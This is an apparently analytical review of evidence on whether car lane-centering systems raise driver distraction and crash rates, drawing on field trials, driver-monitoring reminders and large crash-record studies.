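Drivers who hit the object did differ from the others in how much they trusted the car. Of the 46 drivers who said they had strongly trusted it to handle the situation, 21 hit the object, while none of the other 30 did. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that trusting drivers see the object growing larger but expect the car to act, so they wait longer to respond. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit the object may well have cited trust as the reason.

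In these experiments, watching the road with both hands on the wheel was not always enough to prevent a collision. The experiments cannot isolate the effect of continuous steering, because nobody drove with adaptive cruise control alone. Pipkorn and colleagues cite work by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning, and its users braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control. Drivers can therefore trust the car to brake when it won't, even without lane centering, and some of the 21 might have hit the object even if they had been steering. The setting probably also raised the number of collisions, because the track was empty, the objects were soft and researchers were sitting in the back.

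One part of the Swedish work gives direct evidence about m1, the chance that a driver misses a lane centering failure. Victor and colleagues made the car drift slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive for 16 of the participants, and 6 of them (38%) did not steer back. That is about four times the break-even value of 0.09 in the invented example, although with so few drivers the 95% interval runs from roughly 18% to 61%. Even with an m1 of 38%, lane centering would still be safer under the example's m0 and c if it failed in fewer than about 1 in 400 corrections.

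Holding the wheel may help more in a drift like this than when a stationary object is ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers handled a silent lane drift better if the car made them put their hands on the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders. Hussain and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, similarly found that drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. Someone holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex when it turns the wrong way, but to avoid a stopped car the driver must first realise that the system will not avoid it.

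## What do drivers do with their attention when the car keeps steering?

Drivers who are used to lane centering spend more time on phones, food and the car's screen when it is on than when they steer by hand. Most on-road studies have found this, although they are small and few compare lane centering with adaptive cruise control alone. It is much less clear how many crashes the extra distraction causes, because drivers choose when to look away and the car keeps steering while they do.

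### Adding steering to adaptive cruise control

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant trial. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people near Boston for four weeks each, between November 2016 and May 2019. The drivers could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control alone, or use Pilot Assist, an early version of Volvo's partial automation that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers filmed them and measured how much of the 139 hours analysed on limited-access roads they spent on activities that need both the eyes and the hands, such as handling a phone, using the centre screen, eating or grooming.

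Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by date.

| Group | Weeks | Manual | Adaptive cruise control alone | Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| 2016–17 | 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| 2017–18 (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
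| 2017–18 | 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| 2018–19 (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| 2018–19 | 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In weeks three and four, all three groups spent more of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist than with adaptive cruise control alone. Reagan and colleagues compared each system only with manual driving, using odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something is happening divided by the chance that it isn't. Dividing the ratio for Pilot Assist by the ratio for adaptive cruise control gives an estimate of what the steering added. By this estimate, the odds of these activities in weeks three and four were about 2.0 times as high with the steering in the 2016–17 group, 1.7 times in the 2017–18 group and 1.5 times in the 2018–19 group. In the first two weeks, the odds were about a third lower with the steering in the two earlier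 groups, and 1.8 times as high in the 2018–19 group.

The two earlier groups hardly used Pilot Assist, though. The 24.7% in the table amounts to about nine minutes of activity by ten people, so one long activity by a single driver could account for much of it. The 2018–19 group provides better evidence because its drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours and adaptive cruise control alone for 16 hours. Over the four weeks, they spent 32% of their Pilot Assist time on other activities, compared with 18% of their time with adaptive cruise control alone.

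Even that difference may be partly due to who used the system, since the people who used Pilot Assist most may also have been the ones who ate and used their phones most in any mode. In weeks three and four, the raw percentages for the 2018–19 group imply that the odds were 2.2 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for repeated observations of the same driver, the ratio is only 1.34, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.59.

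It is also unclear why the 2018–19 group was so distracted from the start. These drivers had updated software that kept steering on stretches where the original version had stopped, they drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the systems. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that heavy motorway use may have sped up the change in behaviour.

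*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) had already reported results for the 2016–17 group. These drivers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were about as engaged as in manual driving, or more engaged. But only four of the ten still used adaptive cruise control alone once they knew both systems, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

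According to a correction in that press release, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. That figure appears to come from a different comparison. In the 2024 analysis, 17 is the odds ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks, with an interval of 3.4 to 88, while the increase since the first two weeks is about tenfold. Both figures depend on roughly four minutes of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in weeks three and four.

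Adaptive cruise control alone can also make drivers less attentive. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, followed ten volunteers for four weeks. The odds that drivers were using electronics or had both hands off the wheel rose more over time with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving. So some of the distraction seen with partial automation would probably occur without lane centering, and studies that compare partial automation with manual driving are likely to overstate the effect of the steering.

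### Partial automation and manual driving

The largest of these comparisons is the AAA Foundation study mentioned earlier, which Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich of Virginia Tech published in 2019. In one of its two samples, 50 people drove their own cars, of various makes, for 12 months. The researchers matched each clip of driving with both systems on to a clip of the same driver with the systems available but off, at a similar speed, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. With both on, the odds that an owner was doing something besides driving were 50% higher, and the odds of a task that needed eyes or hands were 80% higher. Owners also looked more often and for longer at things unrelated to driving.

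In the other sample, 120 people each borrowed a car with partial automation for four weeks. They showed the opposite pattern, doing other tasks and looking away from the road more when driving manually. The AAA Foundation suggests they didn't yet trust the system. That fits the two earlier Volvo groups, who were more careful with Pilot Assist during their first two weeks. But the researchers did not match the borrowers' clips by driver or driving conditions, so the two samples differ in method as well as in the drivers' experience.

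Among the owners, errors of judgement, a category that includes speeding, appeared in 17.5% of clips with the systems available but off and 11% with both on. Among the borrowers, speeding was more common with both on. A system that makes its users less attentive could still make them drive more slowly, and a study of glances alone would miss this.

Noble and colleagues similarly found in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (2021) that drivers looked away from the road for longer with automation on. Their 148 samples came from 19 drivers in the Virginia Connected Corridors project, which also supplied the 50 owners above, so the two results are not fully independent.

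*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four naturalistic datasets. Two covered drivers with experience of partial automation, one covered drivers without that experience, and one covered cars with no automation. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. Drivers without experience of it took longer over tasks on the centre screen and instrument panel. The study supports the earlier finding with more data.

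In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) observed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after drivers turned on Autopilot, glances down and toward the centre screen rose "above 18%", and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Reagan and colleagues cite studies, including a 2019 Tesla study by Gaspar and Carney, in which drivers using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car.

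The Tesla comparison is between moments of the same drive, so differences between careful and careless owners cannot explain the result. The result might instead reflect when drivers choose to turn on Autopilot, since a driver who wants to answer a message may turn it on first. If the driver would otherwise have waited until the next stop, Autopilot caused the distraction. If the driver would have answered while driving anyway, Autopilot did not cause the distraction and may have made it safer.

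Virginia Tech researchers plan to study whether drivers turn on partial automation when they are about to do something distracting or are becoming drowsy. The project, described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. It should also show whether results differ in newer cars, since most earlier research used the first versions of these systems.

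### Studies that found little change

A Swedish study found that when drivers repeatedly looked away from the road and back, they did so in almost the same way with driver assistance on as in manual driving. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020), in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, used eye trackers in ten Volvo V60s from the 2014 model year and selected sequences of these glances in daylight on straight, open roads. The median glance away lasted 0.85 seconds with adaptive cruise control and "lane keeping aid" on, and 0.83 seconds in manual driving. The fitted curves imply that about 5% of glances away lasted over two seconds with the systems on, and about 4% without them.

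This doesn't really contradict the other studies. The researchers compared glances only within sequences of alternating attention, so the result would be the same even if drivers had many more such sequences with the systems on. Only two of the 16 drivers appeared in both conditions. "Lane keeping aid" also sounds more like brief corrections near the line than continuous steering, so the result may apply more to lane keeping assistance than to lane centering.

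Measurements of mental workload are mixed as well. Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues retested drivers who had used partial automation for six weeks. The drivers had a higher workload with the automation on than in manual driving. On the simpler of two motorways, however, their workload with automation had fallen since the first test. Drivers may have more attention to spare on easy roads, which are also where they use these systems most.

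### From looking away to crashing

Looking away does not necessarily lead to a crash. Drivers tend to look away when they see nothing threatening ahead, and if lane centering is on, the car will usually stay in its lane while they do. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, the same distracting activity should be safer with partial automation than without it, though they add that nobody has demonstrated this. But all else may not be equal if drivers using partial automation do these activities more often or for longer.

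How long each glance lasts matters more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose that a hazard could appear at any moment and that the driver has to see it within s seconds to avoid it. During a glance of L seconds, the driver will look up too late if the hazard appears in the first L − s seconds. The total dangerous time is therefore the sum, over all glances, of:

max(0, L − s)

Suppose a glance away from the road becomes dangerous after two seconds. Ten glances of 1.5 seconds and three glances of five seconds both add up to 15 seconds, but the first set includes no dangerous time and the second includes nine seconds of it. The number of missed hazards is the dangerous time multiplied by the rate at which hazards appear during it. If lane centering doubled the dangerous time, drivers would miss no more hazards than before as long as they looked away only when hazards were half as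 frequent.

Drivers can do some of this by waiting for light traffic, but they cannot predict sudden hazards such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Reagan and colleagues, citing a 2014 analysis by Victor and colleagues, write that the longer drivers look away, the more likely they are to miss an emerging threat. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites 2006 work by Klauer and colleagues that also links longer disengagement with crashes.

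The older evidence on glances comes from before lane centering was common, so it can't be applied directly to cars that have it. A driver who looks down for five seconds while steering by hand may miss a hazard ahead and drift out of the lane. Lane centering should prevent most of those drifts, but it does nothing about the hazard ahead.

Few of the field studies measure this dangerous time. The AAA Foundation's finding that experienced owners took longer glances is probably the most direct evidence that it increases. In the first two weeks of the Volvo trial, the 2018–19 group's distracting activities lasted 19 seconds on average with Pilot Assist and about 10 seconds in the other two modes. But drivers may look up several times while eating or using a screen, so these averages don't measure how long each glance lasted.

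Distracting activities also carry different risks, but a single percentage for "distraction" counts a minute of eating the same as a minute of texting. In weeks three and four, the 2017–18 Volvo group ate and groomed far more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but spent less time on electronics. Handling a phone, which research on manual driving has repeatedly linked to crashes, increased noticeably with Pilot Assist only in the 2016–17 group.

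Hard braking, a measure closer to crashes, gives a more favorable result. Cicchino describes a study by LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) of people driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free partial automation. In similar conditions, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone. The comparison with adaptive cruise control provides rare evidence about the effect of adding steering. The result is encouraging, but drivers may turn Super Cruise off when they see trouble coming, so any hard braking would be counted under another mode. Hard braking may also be less likely because drivers fail to notice hazards.

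To estimate crash risk from glances, researchers need to know where drivers look, for how long, and what is happening on the road at the time. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) provides part of this information. It uses 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off in uneventful motorway driving to model how long glances last and how the eyes move from one place to another. Other researchers could add simulated hazards to such a model and estimate how often drivers would see them in time. To estimate crash risk, they would still need to know how often real hazards coincide with long glances, which they can't learn from uneventful driving.

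### Reminders to hold the wheel

Carmakers try to limit distraction with reminders, and the study by Mueller and colleagues shows how drivers adapt to them. The researchers gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. The cars ran Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022, before Tesla changed the reminders in its 2023 recall. They checked for the driver's hands only by sensing force on the wheel.

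If the car sensed no force on the wheel, a blue light flashed on the centre screen, with a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually heard one tone, then two. A continuous tone followed, while the car slowed down and Autosteer became unavailable for the rest of the drive. The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. In 98% of cases, the reminder went no further than the flashing light.

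| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the flashing light, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Times a driver lost Autosteer for the rest of the drive | 9 | 1 |

The drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the car before the tones began. By week four they triggered more flashing lights but far fewer tones, and after a reminder they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in week one. The increase in flashing lights understates the change because most of the early ones appeared while the driver was already touching the wheel. Reminders that began with no hand on the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

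In the seconds around the flashing-light reminders, the share of time that drivers spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points between the first and last weeks, as did the share spent on tasks unrelated to driving. The researchers did not analyse the rest of each drive, so this doesn't prove that the drivers became more distracted overall. The drivers were also getting used to the car, and some might have relaxed in the same way in any new car.

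The reminders discouraged the longest lapses. Only four drivers lost Autosteer for ignoring them, and one of the four was responsible for 12 of the 16 times this happened. That driver responded to the reminders faster as the month went on. But three of the four tried to turn Autosteer back on during the same drive, which suggests they had missed or misunderstood the message that it was unavailable.

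A reminder can also distract the driver briefly. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% in the ten seconds before a flashing light to 56% while it was on, and the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. Most of these reminders lasted about three seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 90 metres.

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) saw a similar pattern when a hands-free system turned itself off on real roads. Drivers looked back and forth between the road and the instrument panel, and each look at the road was shorter. They were probably trying to find out what the car was doing just when they most needed to watch the road.

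### Sensing hands or eyes

A sensor that measures force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of driver attention. In 52% of the Tesla reminders that ended at the flashing light, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers could also stop a reminder without looking up. They usually nudged the wheel by hand, but in 3% of cases they used another body part, such as a knee, and in 14% they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel.

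The Volvo trial also suggests that better reminders to hold the wheel don't keep drivers' eyes on the road. The second software update made those reminders more urgent, and hands-free spells with Pilot Assist in weeks three and four averaged 3.8 seconds in the 2018–19 group, compared with 11.1 seconds in the 2016–17 group. Yet the 2018–19 group spent a third of its Pilot Assist time on other activities, more than either earlier group. The groups differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the update, but drivers could clearly satisfy the wheel sensor while doing something else.

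Cameras can check where drivers are looking, and IIHS, which rates these systems, expects carmakers to monitor both eyes and hands. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of the 14 systems IIHS rated met all its requirements. Two Ford systems came close. They issued an alert as soon as something covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera at all, although both detected hands off the wheel.

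These ratings measure what a car can detect, not how its driver behaves. Neither the Volvos nor the Teslas in the field trials used a camera to monitor the driver, so those trials cannot show how much a camera would help. It might help because many of the distracted drivers had a hand on the wheel, and a system that checks only for hands would miss them. But a camera cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. In the Swedish test-track experiments, some drivers hit an object they were looking straight at.

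### Letting the driver share the steering

Carmakers can also design lane centering to stay on while the driver steers, as the Ford and Nissan systems in the IIHS owner survey do. A driver can then move over slightly to give a lorry more room without turning the system off, and may have more reason to keep hold of the wheel.

For that survey, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024) showed the owners videos of a car like theirs overtaking a pickup truck and trailer. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel when the truck drove close to the line, and 48% less likely when it swerved in and out of its lane. On an empty road there was almost no difference.

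The differences are smaller in absolute terms. In the swerving scenario, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. People may also behave differently in traffic from how they answer a survey, and different kinds of people buy each make. Since most owners of every make believed their system stayed on while they steered, any effect of the design would have to come from how the wheel feels rather than from what owners know about the system.

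The owners' usual habits differed very little. About 30% of Tesla and General Motors owners said they drive hands-free most or all of the time when the system is on, compared with about 33% of Ford and Nissan owners. The Ford and General Motors systems allow hands-free driving on some roads, whereas Tesla and Nissan require hands on the wheel. If shared steering keeps drivers more involved, the survey suggests it does so mainly when they can already see a problem, not during the long uneventful stretches when they are most likely to look away.

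## Do cars with lane centering crash less than cars with lane keeping alone?

Crash records show no clear difference between cars with lane centering and similar cars with only lane keeping assistance. In the largest dataset, the two groups ran off the road at almost the same rate, so any harm from the extra distraction is probably small when averaged over all driving. But owners use lane centering for only a small part of their driving, so the comparison could easily miss a large effect while it is on.

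### Road departures in 98 million vehicles

The largest dataset comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which American regulators and carmakers share data. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs it, published the main analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched the vehicles' identification numbers with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed.

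The study compared rates of single-vehicle road departures among cars with different factory-fitted lane systems. It used the number of times each group of cars was hit from behind as a proxy for mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure.

| Lane systems fitted | Road departures | Hits from behind | Departures per 100 hits | Ratio to cars with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,761 | 586,899 | 22.8 | 1 |
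| Warning and lane keeping | 31,408 | 202,283 | 15.5 | 0.68 |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 17,819 | 131,119 | 13.6 | 0.60 |

These raw ratios suggest that cars with lane keeping had 32% fewer road departures and cars with lane centering 40% fewer. However, cars with these systems tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. The groups may also differ in their drivers, roads and types of vehicle. So the researchers used logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes with two possibilities, here a road departure or a hit from behind. The model estimates the ratio for vehicles that are alike in model year, vehicle type, driver's age and sex, speed limit, weather, light and several other respects. The estimated reductions shrank to 5% for lane keeping and 4% with lane centering added.

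When an adjustment removes most of the raw difference, even a small error in it matters. Model year is the hardest factor to adjust for, because few cars built since 2020 lack lane systems. MITRE measured the trend from one model year to the next among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that it continued, and subtracted it from the results for newer cars. If the true trend differed from the assumed one by 1% a year, the estimate for a 2023 car would be off by about 4%, as much as the whole estimated benefit. Such an error matters less when comparing cars with lane centering to cars with lane keeping alone, because it affects both groups, although not equally if lane centering is more common on the newest cars.

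PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) repeats the analysis by injury severity and also adjusts for seat belt use and whether anyone over 65 was in the car.

| Road departures | Reduction with warning and lane keeping (95% interval) | Reduction with lane centering as well (95% interval) | Ratio between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
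| All | 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 7.4%) | 1.01 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 9.2% (5.1% to 13.2%) | 10.6% (4.9% to 15.9%) | 0.98 |

PARTS compared each group with cars that had no lane system, so we can compare lane centering with lane keeping alone by dividing one group's result by the other's. Cars with lane keeping alone had 94.7% as many road departures as cars with no lane system, and cars with lane centering had 95.6% as many. Cars with lane centering therefore had about 1% more road departures than cars with lane keeping alone (0.956 / 0.947 = 1.01). They had about 2% fewer moderate or worse injuries (0.894 / 0.908 = 0.98).

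Based on the published intervals, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.97 to 1.05 for all road departures and 0.91 to 1.06 for those with moderate or worse injuries, if the two estimates were independent. Both estimates use the same unequipped cars, so the range of chance error is probably a little narrower. These intervals don't include any error in the adjustment for model year.

The PARTS researchers nevertheless write that the fullest combination of systems had the "greatest and most consistent" reduction. Across all road departures, however, lane keeping without lane centering did slightly better. For moderate or worse injuries, the fullest combination was ahead by 1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

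The remark relies mostly on road departures that caused fatal or serious injuries. Cars with lane centering had 12% fewer of these (interval 0.9% to 21.2%), and theirs was the only combination with a statistically significant reduction. But a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another do not show that the groups differ. Showing that would require comparing them directly.

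In the January study, the estimated benefit for cars with lane centering was lowest where the speed limit was 65 mph or more, which the PARTS partners called "not intuitive". If lane centering prevented many road departures, its benefit should be greatest on fast roads, where people use it most. The pattern did not appear in the November analysis, which used nearly the same crashes, so it may have been noise.

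The result could also come from using hits from behind as a stand-in for mileage. These crashes require other traffic, whereas road departures are relatively more common on fast rural roads. If owners of cars with lane centering drive more on empty rural motorways, their cars will be hit from behind less often per mile. The method will then underestimate their mileage on those roads and make the cars look worse than they are.

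PARTS also did not estimate whether lane centering changes how often cars hit the vehicle ahead, so its results would not show any such crashes caused by distraction.

Lane keeping assistance may be getting better, which would leave fewer crashes for lane centering to prevent. The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2026) used the same method on General Motors cars from model years 2020 to 2024 and found that lane keeping assistance was associated with 14% fewer road departures with moderate or worse injuries. The figure across the carmakers in PARTS was 9.2%.

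### BMWs and Nissans on limited-access roads

The PARTS results include no BMWs or Nissans, so Cicchino's study of these two makes provides separate evidence. It estimates how much the cars were driven from odometer readings instead of from how often they were hit from behind. Using police reports from 17 states, Cicchino counted crashes in which a car left the road or sideswiped another going the same way, excluding cars changing lanes on purpose. The main analysis covers only limited-access roads, where drivers use partial automation most.

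| | Lane keeping only: crashes (per 100 million miles) | Partial automation as well: crashes (per 100 million miles) | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | 430 (9.2) | 72 (7.8) | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) |
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | 204 (11.2) | 69 (8.5) | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) |

The adjusted ratios account for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex. The BMW ratios also account for the model and certain headlight features. The BMW result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. The Nissan result looks more promising. Rogues with partial automation had 25% fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues with lane keeping alone, though the interval for that ratio only just reaches 1. They also ran into the vehicle ahead 26% less often than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking.

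### The check on slow roads

Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The Rogue's lane keeping and lane centering work only from 37 mph, though lane centering can also steer at lower speeds when the car is following another vehicle. Drivers also rarely use partial automation on these slower roads. If the system caused the Rogue's advantage on motorways, the advantage should mostly disappear on slower roads.

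On slow roads, Rogues with partial automation had lower crash rates, with a rate ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.51 to 0.93) for lane departure crashes and 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) for running into the vehicle ahead. The advantage for running into the vehicle ahead was larger than on motorways. Something other than the system must explain much of this, such as the owners, the places where they drive or other equipment on the cars.

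The slow-road crashes can also serve as a control, much as hits from behind do in the PARTS studies. On limited-access roads, Rogues with partial automation had 69 lane departure crashes and those with lane keeping alone had 204. On slow roads, the counts were 64 and 211. Dividing 69/204 by 64/211 cancels out the mileage and gives a ratio of 1.11. For BMWs, the counts were 72 and 430 on limited-access roads and 63 and 419 on slow roads, which also gives a ratio of 1.11.

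Relative to their record on slow roads, Rogues and BMWs with partial automation did slightly worse on motorways than those without it. The differences could easily be due to chance, as the approximate 95% intervals are 0.75 to 1.65 for the Rogue and 0.77 to 1.60 for the BMWs. The comparisons also use raw counts, with no adjustment for age or state.

The calculation assumes that both groups of owners split their miles between motorways and slow roads in the same way, which may be wrong. People who often drive on motorways have more reason to pay for partial automation. They would have more of their crashes on motorways and fewer on slow roads, which could hide a real benefit. Cicchino could not check this because odometers do not record the type of road.

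### Headlights, option packages and buyers

Headlights may explain part of the Rogue's advantage. IIHS rated the headlights available on these Rogues from poor, its lowest rating, to acceptable, its second highest, but Cicchino's data did not include which headlights each car had. Drivers run off the road more often in the dark, and better headlights help prevent this. On limited-access roads in the dark, Rogues with partial automation had a rate ratio of 0.57 (a 43% lower rate) compared with those that had lane keeping alone. In daylight, when headlights hardly matter, their raw crash rate was only about 12% lower.

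Better headlights would not easily explain why the same cars ran into fewer vehicles on slow roads, since the vehicle ahead usually has its own lights on in the dark. Differences between buyers are a more likely explanation, because partial automation was optional and the people who chose it may be more cautious, drive less at night or live in quieter places.

Such differences could easily produce a ratio of 0.75. Among Rogue drivers, those under 25 had 2.4 times as many lane departure crashes per mile on limited-access roads as those aged 25 to 64, and men had 1.5 times as many as women. Cicchino adjusted for age and sex but had no data on temperament, drinking or tiredness.

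The PARTS data also hint that the driver matters. Lane systems appeared notably less effective in fleet vehicles, such as company or rental cars, than in cars sold to private buyers. Fleet drivers usually did not choose the equipment, so part of the apparent benefit in private cars may come from the kind of person who buys it. Another possible explanation is that fleet drivers switch the systems off more often.

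The ratio of 0.75 for the Rogue may also exaggerate the advantage of lane centering over lane keeping assistance that is switched on. The Rogue's lane keeping assistance turns off at the end of each trip, and the driver must turn it on again for the next one, while the lane departure warning keeps its previous setting. Many of the Rogues with "lane keeping only" therefore probably had just the warning on.

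Carmakers often sell features as a package, which causes a similar problem. The automatic emergency braking on some BMWs used radar alone and worked only up to 35 mph. On the same models with adaptive cruise control, it also used a camera and worked at all speeds. A study that compared these cars could easily mistake the effect of better emergency braking for an effect of cruise control. Cicchino left out rear-end crashes involving BMWs for this reason.

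### Insurance claims

That difference in brakes may have affected an earlier result. Cicchino summarises two 2021 studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, of insurance claims for the same BMW and Nissan models. BMWs with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than BMWs without it. For those that also had adaptive cruise control, the reduction was 25%, perhaps because of the stronger brakes. Adding lane centering to that package brought no further reduction.

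This last comparison is close to one between lane centering and lane keeping alone, because both groups had adaptive cruise control and the better brakes. The Nissan study gave a similar result. Automatic emergency braking was associated with 8% fewer property damage claims, and neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced them further.

However, claims data are poorly suited to this question because they include crashes of every kind on every kind of road, including bumps in car parks. HLDI also counted claims per year of insurance, not per mile. Cicchino cites an IIHS estimate that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving and it prevented every such crash while in use, police-reported crashes would fall by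 only about 3%. HLDI's study of Teslas, which the next section covers, also relies on claims.

### Cadillacs with Super Cruise

In Cicchino's study, some of the cars with lane keeping alone had no adaptive cruise control, so any effect of the cruise control is mixed with that of the steering. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), from UMTRI and General Motors, came closer to isolating the effect of the steering in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*. They compared Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise, the hands-free system. Both groups had lane keeping assistance, blind spot alerts and the same type of automatic emergency braking. General Motors offered that braking system together with adaptive cruise control, so the comparison cars probably had adaptive cruise control too. The main analysis counted only crashes on the mapped roads where Super Cruise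 works.

These restrictions left only 276 relevant crashes on those roads in 12 states, and just 18 of them involved a car with Super Cruise. With hits from behind as the control, the odds ratio was 1.58 for sideswipes (interval 0.69 to 3.61) and 0.59 for running into the vehicle ahead (0.13 to 2.60). Only one car with Super Cruise had run off the road, too few to estimate an odds ratio.

Cars with Super Cruise had more sideswipes, but this was also true on roads where the system does not work, so the system is probably not the cause. Using sideswipes on those roads as the control lowers the odds ratio to 1.07. The slow-road check used the same reasoning to rule out an apparent benefit. Sideswipes are a poor measure in any case, and PARTS excluded them because police reports often do not show which car left its lane.

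General Motors also had its own data on whether Super Cruise was on in eight of the crashes, and it was on at about the time of one. Drivers use Super Cruise for about 18% of their driving on these roads, so one or two of the eight would be expected if it made no difference. But with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the share with the system on runs from 0.3% to 53%, so the result is also compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

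Even in that single case, Leslie and colleagues could not establish whether Super Cruise had played any part. The driver hit another vehicle near the place where the system had stopped steering because of a fault or some other limit.

### How low use hides an effect

All of these studies compare cars that have lane centering with cars that do not, whether or not the driver was using it. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, used data sent wirelessly from thousands of cars to measure how much people use Super Cruise. According to Cicchino's summary, drivers of 28% of the cars that had it never used it on the roads where it works. In the other cars, drivers used it for an average of 40% of their miles on those roads, but nearly half used it for less than a tenth.

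The average over all cars would then be about 29%, but Leslie and colleagues quote 18% from the same research. One figure may be an average over drivers and the other an average over miles. Drivers also made little use of Volvo's Pilot Assist. In a trial that Cicchino describes, they had it on for 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, and individual drivers' shares ranged from 0.2% to 65%.

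A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of target crashes that would happen during driving with lane centering on, if the system had no effect. Let r be the rate ratio while the system is on, compared with the same driving without it. The other crashes, a share of 1 − f, stay as they are. The ratio that a study of equipped cars would find is therefore:

equipped ratio = 1 − f + f × r

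If f is 0.15, for example, a system that halves crash risk while in use gives an equipped ratio of 0.925, a reduction of only 7.5%.

The value of f is probably lower than the share of miles driven with the system on, because drivers tend to use these systems in light traffic and on straighter roads, where they would have had fewer crashes anyway. If Super Cruise is on for 18% of the miles on suitable roads, an f of 0.15 or less is plausible for those roads.

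Rearranging the formula gives the effect in use that a study's result implies:

r = 1 − (1 − equipped ratio)/f

Applying this to Cicchino's interval for BMWs gives very different answers depending on f. Because r cannot be negative, the table shows values below zero as 0.

| Share of target crashes in driving with the system on (f) | Lowest possible equipped ratio | Ratio in use that fits the BMW interval |
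|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 to 4.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 to 2.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 to 1.17 |

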